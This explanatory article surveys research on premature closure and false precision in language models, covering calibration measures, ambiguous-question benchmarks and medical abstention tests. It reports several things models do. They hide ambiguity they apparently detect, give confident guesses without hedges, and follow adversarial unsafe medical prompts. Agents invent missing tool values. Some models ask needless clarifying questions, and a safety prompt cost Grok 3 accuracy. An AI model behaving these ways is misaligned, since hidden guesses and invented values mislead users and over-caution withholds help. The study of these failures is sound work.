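# Premature closure and false precision in language-model answers

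## What premature closure and false precision are, and how they are measured

Premature closure means committing to one answer while alternatives that matter are still open. False precision means stating an answer more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence supports. The first term comes from research on medical diagnosis and the second from measurement, but both now also describe common faults in large language models. A model will often answer one sensible reading of a question without mentioning another. It will also often give the exact day of an event when it can reliably recall only the year.

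The two faults overlap. A model that names an exact day when it has evidence only for the year has also ruled out every other day of that year too early. But a model can close prematurely without false precision, for example by answering the wrong reading of a question in suitably vague terms.

### Origins in diagnosis and measurement

Doctors have studied premature closure since at least the 1980s. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, gave three written cases to physicians, residents and medical students and asked for a complete list of each patient's problems. Premature closure was frequent, and the rate was about the same at every level of training. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of which involved a death. It defined premature closure as the failure to keep considering reasonable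 alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis, and found that this was the most common cause of error, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

Researchers still disagree about whether closure is itself the root of the error. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had 58 medical students diagnose twelve written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading detail. When the detail came at the start, the mean accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.11 (out of 1), and the students read faster, taking 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. When it came at the end, accuracy fell less and reading time did not change significantly. The researchers interpret this as a direct observation of premature closure, though they acknowledge that students who read on only to confirm a first guess might also speed up.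 They had also told the students to work quickly and trust first impressions. They think closure results from a doctor's confidence in an early hypothesis and that limited knowledge makes the doctor susceptible, which is hard to reconcile with the 2005 finding.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, applied the term to language models. They define it as inappropriate commitment under uncertainty, which means answering or advising when the safer response was to clarify, abstain, escalate or refuse. This definition is broader than the diagnostic one because it also covers complying with an unsafe instruction. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention (declining to give a definite answer), distinguishes three reasons a model may decline: the question has no answer, the model's confidence is low, or a reply would conflict with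 human values. Only the first two concern closure.

Unit conversion gives a simple example of false precision. If a speedometer accurate to about one mile per hour reads 60, converting the reading gives 96.56064 kilometres per hour, but the last five digits are meaningless. Metrologists avoid this by quoting an uncertainty to at most two significant digits and rounding the result to match. Psychologists call the same fault in people's beliefs overprecision. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes it from overrating one's own performance and from overrating oneself relative to others. The usual test asks for a range that the person is 90% sure contains, say, the length of the Nile. Such ranges contain the true value less than half the time. Language models also give ranges that are too narrow. In tests reported in *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki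 and colleagues, 2025), ranges that should have contained the true value 99% of the time did so 65% of the time.

### A closed answer can be true

Premature closure differs from hallucination, the better-known fault in which a language model produces plausible falsehoods. An answer is prematurely closed if the model committed to it while relevant questions were still open, even if the answer turns out to be right.

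*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 142 factual questions, both in their original form and with the subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The tests were run in May 2026 on five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download): Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. The models still answered 31.8% of the stripped prompts correctly. Not all of these answers were lucky guesses, since some stripped questions still pointed fairly strongly to one answer. But a model that names a tribe without knowing which chief the user means has closed prematurely even if the tribe is right, and a benchmark that checks only the final answer will count that as a success.

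Conversely, Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that models may reproduce a false association from their training data confidently and consistently. The answer is then false even though the model's outputs show no sign of an alternative.

### Three reasons why alternatives stay open

Sometimes the user's meaning is unclear. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, and more knowledge of cinema won't settle which film the user means.

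In other cases the question is clear and has a single answer, but the model lacks the information needed to give it. Asking for a private person's birthday is the standard example.

An answer can also be premature because the available evidence doesn't settle the question. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) describes a patient who has been tired for two months and looks iron deficient. A careful clinician orders more blood tests, which may reveal coeliac disease, an autoimmune condition that impairs iron absorption. The clinician understands the question and knows the medicine, but should wait for the results before answering.

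The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The model should ask for clarification if the question is unclear, search or say "I don't know" if it lacks knowledge, and seek another test if the evidence is thin. Picking one answer is not premature closure when a question has several correct answers and the choice between them doesn't matter. For example, a model asked for an animal that lives in the desert can just say "camel".

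A single confidence number doesn't distinguish between these situations. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 sets of three related questions: one with a unique answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. They tested sixteen ways of scoring uncertainty on GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and graded each method on how well it ranked good responses above bad ones (0 for random order, 1 for perfect). Every method scored lower when the vague questions were mixed in, and lower on questions with several acceptable answers, than on the unique-answer questions alone. The best method on the unique-answer questions scored 0.64, which fell to 0.43 with the vague questions mixed in. The models' own stated confidence scored 0.61 on the unique-answer questions and 0.26 on those with several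 acceptable answers.

The sources also interact. Tang and colleagues distinguish ambiguity in the question from ambiguity a given model can act on. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film has only one answer to give, so the question is not ambiguous for that model. Similarly, Li and colleagues measure whether evidence is sufficient by how often a given model answers correctly from it, so the same patient notes can be enough for one model but not another.

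### One reply drawn from many

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. The model thus defines a probability distribution over all possible continuations of the prompt, but the user reads only one.

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Each reply reads like a fact, and only comparing them shows that the model was guessing. If the software always takes the most likely token instead of drawing at random, the same date comes back each time, so repeating the question no longer reveals the guessing.

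Researchers sample a model's answers to the same question many times and study how much the answers vary. Ellinger and Groh draw twenty answers and keep the most exact value on which at least sixteen agree. In their illustration, sampled birth dates for Albert Einstein disagree on the day and month but all fall in 1879, so the model should give only the year. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a method that gives the samples back to the model as its "belief state". It prompts the model to ask a question if the user can resolve the disagreement by saying what they meant, and to abstain if the samples contradict each other because the model lacks knowledge. Agreement among samples is evidence that the model would give the same answer again, which is weaker than evidence that the answer is right.

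Two stages of training shape the distribution. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage tends to produce errors even when the collection contains none. For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, the expected error rate is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training, which includes training on human preferences and on graded tasks, then changes which replies are likely. It can make replies such as "I don't know" or "which film?" more or less common, depending on what the raters and graders reward.

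### One question, four replies

Suppose the snake question has three readings, and that 50% of the people who ask it mean the 1967 film, 30% the 2016 film and 20% the 2003 sequel, in which Jim Cummings voiced the snake. (The percentages are invented.) Suppose also that the model knows all three names. For every hundred people who ask, four possible replies work out like this:

| Reply | People left with the wrong name and no hint of it | Extra turns of conversation |
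|---|---|---|
| "Sterling Holloway." | 50 | 0 |
| "Which film do you mean?" | 0 | 100 |
| All three films, each with its name | 0 | 0 |
| "Sterling Holloway, if you mean the 1967 film." | 0 | 50 |

Answering with only the name is premature closure because it treats a reading with probability 0.5 as though it had probability 1. A user who meant the 2016 film cannot tell from the reply that anything went wrong. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a single best guess forces hidden assumptions about the user's intent, and the error can then spread into later decisions. Picking a reading at random in proportion to its probability would match the user's meaning only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), rather than 50%.

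Listing every answer works best here because the answers are two words long. If the user had asked for a contract and the request had three possible readings, the model would have to write three contracts. Stating the assumption takes few words even when the answer is long, but it helps only if the user reads it and can still correct the model. If the model is about to delete files, the correction may come too late, so it should ask first. Models seldom state the assumption unprompted. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, 27 of 471 attempted answers to stripped questions (5.7%) named an assumed subject or noted that something was missing.

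### Measures

The simplest measures count what the model did. The *answer rate*, or coverage, is the share of prompts a model answers instead of abstaining or asking. The *error rate among attempted answers*, or selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. The two rates need to be read together. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, removing the subject of the question cut the answer rate from 98.3% to 66.3% and raised the error rate among attempts from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of all prompts that ended in a wrong answer changed little, from 38.5% to 34.5%, so a reader who saw only that share would conclude that the missing information did no harm.

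Human raters can mistake a clarifying question for a wrong answer. In Sadi and colleagues' study, the two raters marked as incorrect many replies that only asked for the missing information. Both raters scored the same 19 replies of this kind and marked all of them incorrect, so checking their agreement could not have exposed the problem. A later audit reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

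ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and six are right, the single bin has a gap of |0.6 − 0.9|, so the ECE is 0.3. If it gives ten more answers with 50% confidence and eight are right, the second bin also has a gap of 0.3, in the other direction, and the ECE stays at 0.3. But average confidence and accuracy across all twenty answers are both 70%, so overconfidence, defined as average confidence minus accuracy, is zero. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) report both figures for this reason in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The eleven models they tested, mostly from 2024 and 2025 and including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 88% stated confidence and 79% accuracy, but most were underconfident on the easiest tests.

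The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower score is better. In the first set of ten, the six right answers contribute 0.01 each and the four wrong ones 0.81 each, which average to a score of 0.33. If the model had stated 60% every time, its score would have been 0.24 and its ECE zero. It would have been perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence would not have helped a reader identify the four wrong answers.

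The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, which gives 0.83. If all the answers have the same confidence, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Sadi and colleagues applied the measure to hedges, such as "might" and "I think", that a model adds without being asked. They got 0.56, which means the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

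An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that calibration can improve a lot while separation stays the same. Before the model Kimi K2.6 diagnosed real emergency-department cases, they had it judge whether it had enough information to be right. Its raw confidence had a Brier score of 0.219 and an AUROC of 0.686. Rescaling the confidence with a fixed formula to fit the observed success rates lowered the Brier score to 0.124 but left the AUROC unchanged, because rescaling does not change the ranking of the cases. Only training the model on the same cases with varying amounts of evidence improved both, to 0.105 and 0.844.

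All of these measures depend on the answer key. If the key for the snake question lists only Sterling Holloway, a model that gives that name with 99% confidence scores very well on all of them, even though half the people asking wanted someone else.

### The cost of doubt

A model that always outputs "I don't know" would avoid premature closure and, as Kalai and colleagues note, make no errors, but it would be useless. Milder versions of this behavior are also a risk. When Handler and colleagues added a safety prompt to their medical tests, premature closure fell in every model, but Grok 3 also became less accurate on questions that had a right answer.

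The snake example gives a rough rule for when to ask. Let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, and let an unnoticed wrong answer be as bad for the user as w extra turns of conversation. Answering without asking loses the equivalent of (1 − p) × w turns on average, and asking takes one turn, so asking is better only when w is greater than 1 ÷ (1 − p). At p = 0.5 the threshold is 2, so asking is worthwhile for almost anything that matters. At p = 0.98 it is 50, and a model that asked "which film?" would delay 98 users in every 100 to help the other two. That is sensible before a surgical procedure, where a mistake could be serious, but not in a pub quiz.

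When a model is uncertain about an exact value, it can often give a less exact answer instead of declining. Ellinger and Groh score dates on a logarithmic scale, by how far they narrow down a span of 1,000 years. A correct full date scores 1, a correct year 0.54, a correct decade 0.36 and "I don't know" 0, while a wrong answer at any level loses a point. A model that can reliably give the year 1879 but not the day would score 0.54 by giving only the year and 0 by abstaining, and would risk losing a point by guessing the day.

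## Ambiguous questions: models that can see the ambiguity and answer anyway

The question about the snake in *The Jungle Book* is typical of what people type into a search engine. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, had annotators search Wikipedia for every possible answer to 14,042 questions that people had put to Google. More than half of the questions given to two annotators had several answers, compared with 47% of those given to only one, presumably because one person misses readings that two would find.

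Often nothing in a question's wording shows that it can be read in two ways. Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out seems to want a single date, but the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. Someone who asks in which season Meredith and Derek get married in *Grey's Anatomy* may not know that they marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7.

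Min and colleagues wanted a system that would list every answer, each with a reworded question that it answers. Researchers have since used the same questions to test how chat models respond when they aren't told that a question is ambiguous.

### A thousand questions and ten models

Su and Cardie, in *Knowing but Not Showing*, published in May 2026, drew 1,000 of these questions, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. They distinguish six types of ambiguity:

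| Type | What the question leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which of several namesakes | "Who is Ben Stone?" |
| Version | Which edition or remake | "Who played Annie?" (there are films from 1982, 1999 and 2014) |
| Scope | How broad an answer the user wants | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" |
| Semantic | What the words mean | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" (a translation or a cultural symbol) |
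| Locale | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" |

Su and Cardie had ten models answer the questions and, separately, judge whether each question was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano then labelled each response by whether it contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Most of the ten models were old by May 2026. Six came from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and two from the Qwen2.5 family. The other two were a Claude Sonnet and a Claude Haiku, which the paper lists as version 3.5 in the main text and 4.5 in an appendix.

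Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and Qwen2.5 7B answered the fewest, 85.7%. Claude Haiku asked a clarifying question most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, while seven models asked on fewer than 1%. Haiku also asked on 5.4% of the clear questions, so it was no more likely to ask when a question was ambiguous. Only Claude Sonnet asked noticeably more often when the question was ambiguous (2.3%) than when it was clear (0.2%).

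GPT-5 nano's labels are slightly inconsistent. It labeled GPT-4.1 as answering 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, asking for clarification on about 0.3% and refusing none, so it should have labeled at least 99% of the replies as plain answers, but it labeled only 91.7% that way. Even if every inconsistently labeled reply contained a clarifying question that GPT-5 nano missed, no model's rate of asking would rise by more than about 12 percentage points.

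Each model also answered the questions with relevant Wikipedia passages provided. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. They also made the models, which already rarely asked for clarification, ask even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4% and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. This is a bad sign for assistants that search before they answer, since a passage about the 2016 *Jungle Book* doesn't show which film the user had in mind.

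### How much the models know

Su and Cardie argue that the models recognise ambiguity but don't reveal it. GPT-4.1, for example, judged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous when asked directly. But it also judged 51.8% of the clear questions to be ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones and know nothing. Averaging a model's accuracy on the ambiguous questions with its accuracy on the clear ones corrects for this, and a coin toss then scores 50%. Without passages, the models did as follows:

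| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Average accuracy on the two | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 62% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 60% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 59% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 56% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 55% | 0.5% |
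| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 54% | 4.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 52% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 51% | 1.9% |

The mean is 56%, so "knowing" is too strong a word for most of these models. GPT-4.1 was right 66% of the time when it called a question ambiguous, in a sample where 57.5% of the questions were ambiguous.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be questions with readings that the annotators missed. Min and colleagues admit that nobody can be sure of finding every interpretation. The judging prompt also set a low bar by counting a question as ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts". But GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the reworded questions ambiguous, even though annotators had written them to leave only one reading.

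The evidence better supports the "not showing" half of the claim. GPT-4.1 flagged ambiguous questions 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, but almost none of that difference appeared in its answers. Giving the models passages widened the gap between recognizing ambiguity and showing it. Nine of the ten models got better at telling the two kinds of question apart (the mean rose to 60%), while the models that had asked for clarification most often did so less.

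Earlier tests of direct judgment gave similar results. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of about 12,000 queries covering eight kinds of ambiguity, including contradictory instructions and made-up entities. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the ambiguous ones with 54% accuracy, and smaller models called most queries ambiguous. Having the models reason first, or showing them examples, helped little. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote clarifying questions, human judges found only about half of them useful. When the query lacked a detail such as a time or place, about half of the failed questions asked about the wrong thing.

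In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 70B repeatedly read a passage and list every plausible answer to a question. A small classifier then used how often each answer appeared to predict whether the question was ambiguous. A question is probably clear if one answer keeps recurring and probably ambiguous if several do, while rare answers are more likely to be mistakes. This method was right 62% to 71% of the time on three datasets, compared with 47% to 54% for the same model's direct yes-or-no judgments. The classifier's results are better evidence than those judgments that a model can carry information about ambiguity without stating it, although the passages supplied the competing answers.

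### When something is visibly missing

The stripped questions in the study by Sadi and colleagues have a kind of ambiguity that is easier to notice. The five models asked for the missing subject or declined to answer on 33.7% of them, with little variation between models (31.7% to 35.9%). They guessed on the rest, and their error rate was higher than on the complete questions.

Each question appeared with and without its subject, and comparing the two versions shows that the missing subject caused much of the error. In 469 cases a model answered both versions. In 97 of these it was right on the complete question and wrong on the incomplete one, and in 20 the reverse was true. The effect varied by model, with Gemma 3 27B's error rate rising from 41.7% to 60.0% but Nemotron 3 Super's only from 40.7% to 43.5%. Fourteen of the 142 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models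 never saw, which made even the complete versions unanswerable. Without those questions, the overall error rate still rose from 34.1% to 48.8%.

Users would have had little warning that an answer was wrong, since 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to stripped questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also seldom named the subject they had assumed.

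These models asked for clarification about a third of the time, while Su and Cardie's almost never did, most likely because "Of which tribe was this chief?" is visibly incomplete. Even a reader who knows no history can see that it refers to someone it doesn't name. The Harry Potter question seems complete, and only someone who knows about the London premiere can tell that it has two answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) makes the same distinction between ambiguity that shows on the surface and ambiguity that takes knowledge to detect. Surface ambiguity is also easier to ask about, because a generic request for more detail is enough, while the other kind needs a question that names the possible readings.

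The two studies also used different models and prompts, and Sadi and colleagues counted refusals together with clarifying questions. But newer models don't seem to explain the difference. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave AmbigQA questions to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without mentioning ambiguity. Both usually tried to answer straight away, making an average of 0.81 and 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation, respectively.

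Recent models do ask for clarification when the ambiguity is visible. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions whose ambiguity a reader could recognise from the wording. Fourteen of the sixteen model set-ups tested averaged between about one and two clarifying turns per conversation, though a benchmark built around clarification may have encouraged asking. But models do not always ask when information is visibly missing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that agents which lack a value needed to run a tool tend to make one up.

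### Teaching models to ask

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that post-training makes models reluctant to ask clarifying questions. Human raters usually compare two possible next replies without seeing what follows, so a guess may look like a more complete answer than a clarifying question. Benchmark grading may also favor guesses.

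Their remedy is to judge a reply by how the conversation ends:

1. Take a question with several known answers, and create one simulated user for each answer.
2. Let each simulated user respond to a proposed clarifying question, and let the model then give its final answer.
3. Score the clarifying question by the share of users who get the answer they wanted. Score a direct answer by the share of users it satisfies immediately. If the scores are equal, prefer the direct answer.
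4. Train the model to favour the reply with the higher score.

In the snake example, answering "Sterling Holloway" satisfies one user in three. Asking "Which film do you mean?" satisfies all three if the model knows all three voice actors. If it knows only Holloway, asking also satisfies one user in three, and the method prefers the direct answer when the two are tied. The method therefore discourages clarifying questions when the model couldn't use the reply.

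Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three small models this way and tested them on AmbigQA. The scores below are F1 out of 100, which falls when a model leaves out a wanted answer or gives a wrong one.

| Training | Average model turns | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained with ratings of single replies | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
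| Always asks, trained with simulated outcomes | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained with simulated outcomes | about 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Simulating the outcome clearly produced better questions than rating single replies did, but some of the gain over direct answering looks artificial. Llama 2's score also rose on clear questions, from 25.4 to 38.3, although those had nothing to clarify. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as a sign that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer in general. The simulated users may instead have given hints, because each one saw the intended answer before replying, which a real person asking the question wouldn't have. The researchers threw out replies that stated the answer, but a reply can narrow the options without stating it.

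The models also learned what to ask better than they learned when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering directly agreed with the human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time. Choosing at random, with the same number of direct answers, would have agreed 52.1% of the time.

Simply telling a current model to ask is cheaper than training, but it can overshoot. Dutta and colleagues paired GPT-5.4 with a simulated user who had one particular reading in mind and revealed it only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. On AmbigQA questions, three versions of the instructions gave these results:

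| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Average turns | Accuracy | Conversations with no wrong assumption or wasted question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 31.8% |
| Ask if the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 4.20 | 59.8% | 24.6% |
| Detailed guidance on when to ask | 0.68 | 2.10 | 64.7% | 39.5% |

When told to ask questions, GPT-5.4 returned an average of 1.83 times per conversation to points it had already raised or settled. For example, models in these tests would establish what the user meant by "why" and then keep splitting that meaning into finer variants. The detailed guidance came from an automated review of 600 earlier conversations from the same three benchmarks that the researchers used for testing. The guidance helped, but about 60% of conversations still contained a mistake of one kind or the other.

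Asking did less harm when the task left few things open. For requests to draw a chart from a table, the plain instruction to ask only lengthened conversations from 1.83 to 2.30 turns, and accuracy stayed at about 70%.

### The cost of needless questions

If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification every time it classified one of Su and Cardie's questions as ambiguous, it would have done so for about 434 ambiguous questions and 220 clear ones. That is roughly one unnecessary request for every two necessary ones. If only 10% of questions were ambiguous and the error rates stayed the same, it would make about six unnecessary requests for each necessary one.

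Suppose also that a direct answer would satisfy half of the people who ask an ambiguous question. Then only about 7% of GPT-4.1's clarifying questions would prevent an answer to the wrong reading. By the rule from the snake example, asking would be worthwhile only if such an answer were at least as bad as about fourteen extra turns. A wrong answer about a legal deadline may well be that bad, but one about a film's release date hardly would be. Better detection of ambiguity would change this calculation more than greater willingness to ask.

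Once some models start asking clarifying questions, they also ask more than they need to. In the tests by Ta and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the intended reading about equally often (79.3% and 79.5%), but GPT-4.1 took 1.20 clarifying turns on average and Llama 4 Scout took 2.14. K2-Think V2 took about four and succeeded only 74% of the time. Contradictory replies from the simulated user raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's clarifying turns from 1.07 to 2.33 and lowered its success rate from 71% to 67%.

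### Answering without choosing silently

A model can avoid the extra turn of a clarifying question by answering every reading, as in the AmbigQA task. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2023), in *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*, generated a large set of unambiguous questions from Wikipedia and let a model draw on it when writing a long answer. This improved recall of the different answers by 15% relative to earlier systems. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead proposed asking the user a clarifying question, so that the reply could identify the right reading. It supplied clarifying questions for 5,653 ambiguous questions.

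To list every answer correctly, a model has to know them all. Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions had 4.3 readings on average. When the models received each reading as a separate, fully specified question, the best model got every reading right for only 21.6% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models passages raised the best result to 24.7%. Even if these models had thought of every reading, their lists would usually have contained at least one error.

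A model that states its assumption needs only one correct answer. This remedy has the least evidence behind it, partly because the usual tests give no credit for it. In Su and Cardie's scheme, "Sterling Holloway, if you mean the 1967 film" counts as a plain answer. In the scheme used by Dutta and colleagues, the same reply counts as a wrong assumption if the user meant the 2016 film, just as it would if the model had given only the name.

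## Medical questions that have no safe direct answer

A wrong guess about a symptom can do serious harm, unlike a wrong guess about a film. Instead of guessing, a model can ask for details or say that it doesn't know, and with medical questions it can also send the patient to a doctor or refuse to go along with a dangerous plan. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Handler and colleagues tested how often five models used these alternatives when they should have. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were new at the time, while Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 dated from 2025.

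### Exam questions and open conversations

One part of the study used multiple-choice questions from two collections: MedQA, based on the US medical licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which draws on more than 60 medical schools in Africa. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, removed the right answer from half the questions in each set, and shuffled the altered questions in with the intact ones. They told the models to choose the best option or abstain if none was appropriate, but didn't say which questions they had altered. The *false action rate* is the share of altered questions on which a model chose an option instead of abstaining.

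The other part used open-ended replies. HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 physicians. Handler and colleagues selected 861 of its questions and added 191 adversarial queries from a harder companion, HealthBench Professional, in which physicians had tried to lure models into unsafe answers. What counted as premature closure depended on the kind of question:

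| Kind of question | Number | Counted as premature closure |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing, low risk | 181 | Answering without asking for clarification |
| Information missing, possibly urgent | 180 | Giving advice without appropriate escalation, such as sending the patient to emergency care |
| Uncertain in other ways | 250 | Answering confidently, with no hedge or clarifying question |
| Enough information given | 250 | Nothing, since a direct answer is appropriate |
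| Adversarial | 191 | Answering confidently instead of clarifying, expressing uncertainty, escalating or declining |

The models did every test twice, once with a baseline prompt and once with a "safety prompt" that encouraged caution. Each cell below gives the rate of premature closure under the baseline prompt, then under the safety prompt.

| Model | HealthBench | Adversarial queries | MedQA, right answer removed | AfriMed-QA, right answer removed |
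|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% | 64% → 42% | 68% → 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% | 81% → 65% | 82% → 66% |
| Grok 3 | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% | 75% → 29% | 73% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% | 55% → 48% | 53% → 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% | 78% → 53% | 74% → 48% |

The tests don't seem to measure a single trait. Under the baseline prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst model on both exams and the best on the adversarial queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on the exams and second worst on HealthBench. Only five models were compared, and adding a few more could change the rankings, but a hospital that chose its model by false action rate could not have assumed that the model would do well on the other two measures.

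### How much the exam format explains

Exam candidates are supposed to pick the best option available, and a model trained on thousands of exam questions has rarely seen one where every option is wrong. Its choice of an answer on an exam may therefore be weak evidence of how it would treat a patient. Some of the altered questions may also still have had a defensible answer, because when a question asks for the most appropriate next step and the best one has been removed, the second best may be reasonable.

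*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an earlier study by Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), gives an idea of how often an altered question still has an acceptable answer. The study replaced the right answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether that option was correct, and only 68 questions passed. Handler and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, describe no such check. If 32% of their altered MedQA questions still had an acceptable answer and the models always chose it, the false action rate on the remaining questions would be about 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. So flawed questions could explain a good part of the result, but probably not most of it for the worst models.

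Bedi and colleagues tested six models in March and April 2025, asking them to reason step by step. All six did worse on the altered questions than on the originals. DeepSeek R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, though the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how much. The researchers take the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning through the case. Premature closure would also produce these drops if the models settled on a plausible option before checking whether any option was right.

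Both studies tested DeepSeek R1. It chose "None of the other answers" on 84% of Bedi and colleagues' questions but abstained on only 22% of Handler and colleagues' altered MedQA questions. The questions and prompts differed, and the words "None of the other answers" may themselves lead a model to consider that the other options are all wrong. Still, R1 seems able to reject every option much more often than it does when it has to leave the answer blank to do so. A high false action rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell when the options are all wrong.

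### Low-risk and urgent questions

In the open conversations, closure was much more common when information was missing and nothing suggested danger. Rates for these questions under the baseline prompt ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1, compared with 5% to 36% when information was missing and the case might be urgent. The overall HealthBench rates don't show this difference, and they include the 250 questions with enough information, which could never count as closure. Without those questions, GPT-5.4's overall rate rises from 21% to about 29% and DeepSeek R1's from 45% to about 63%.

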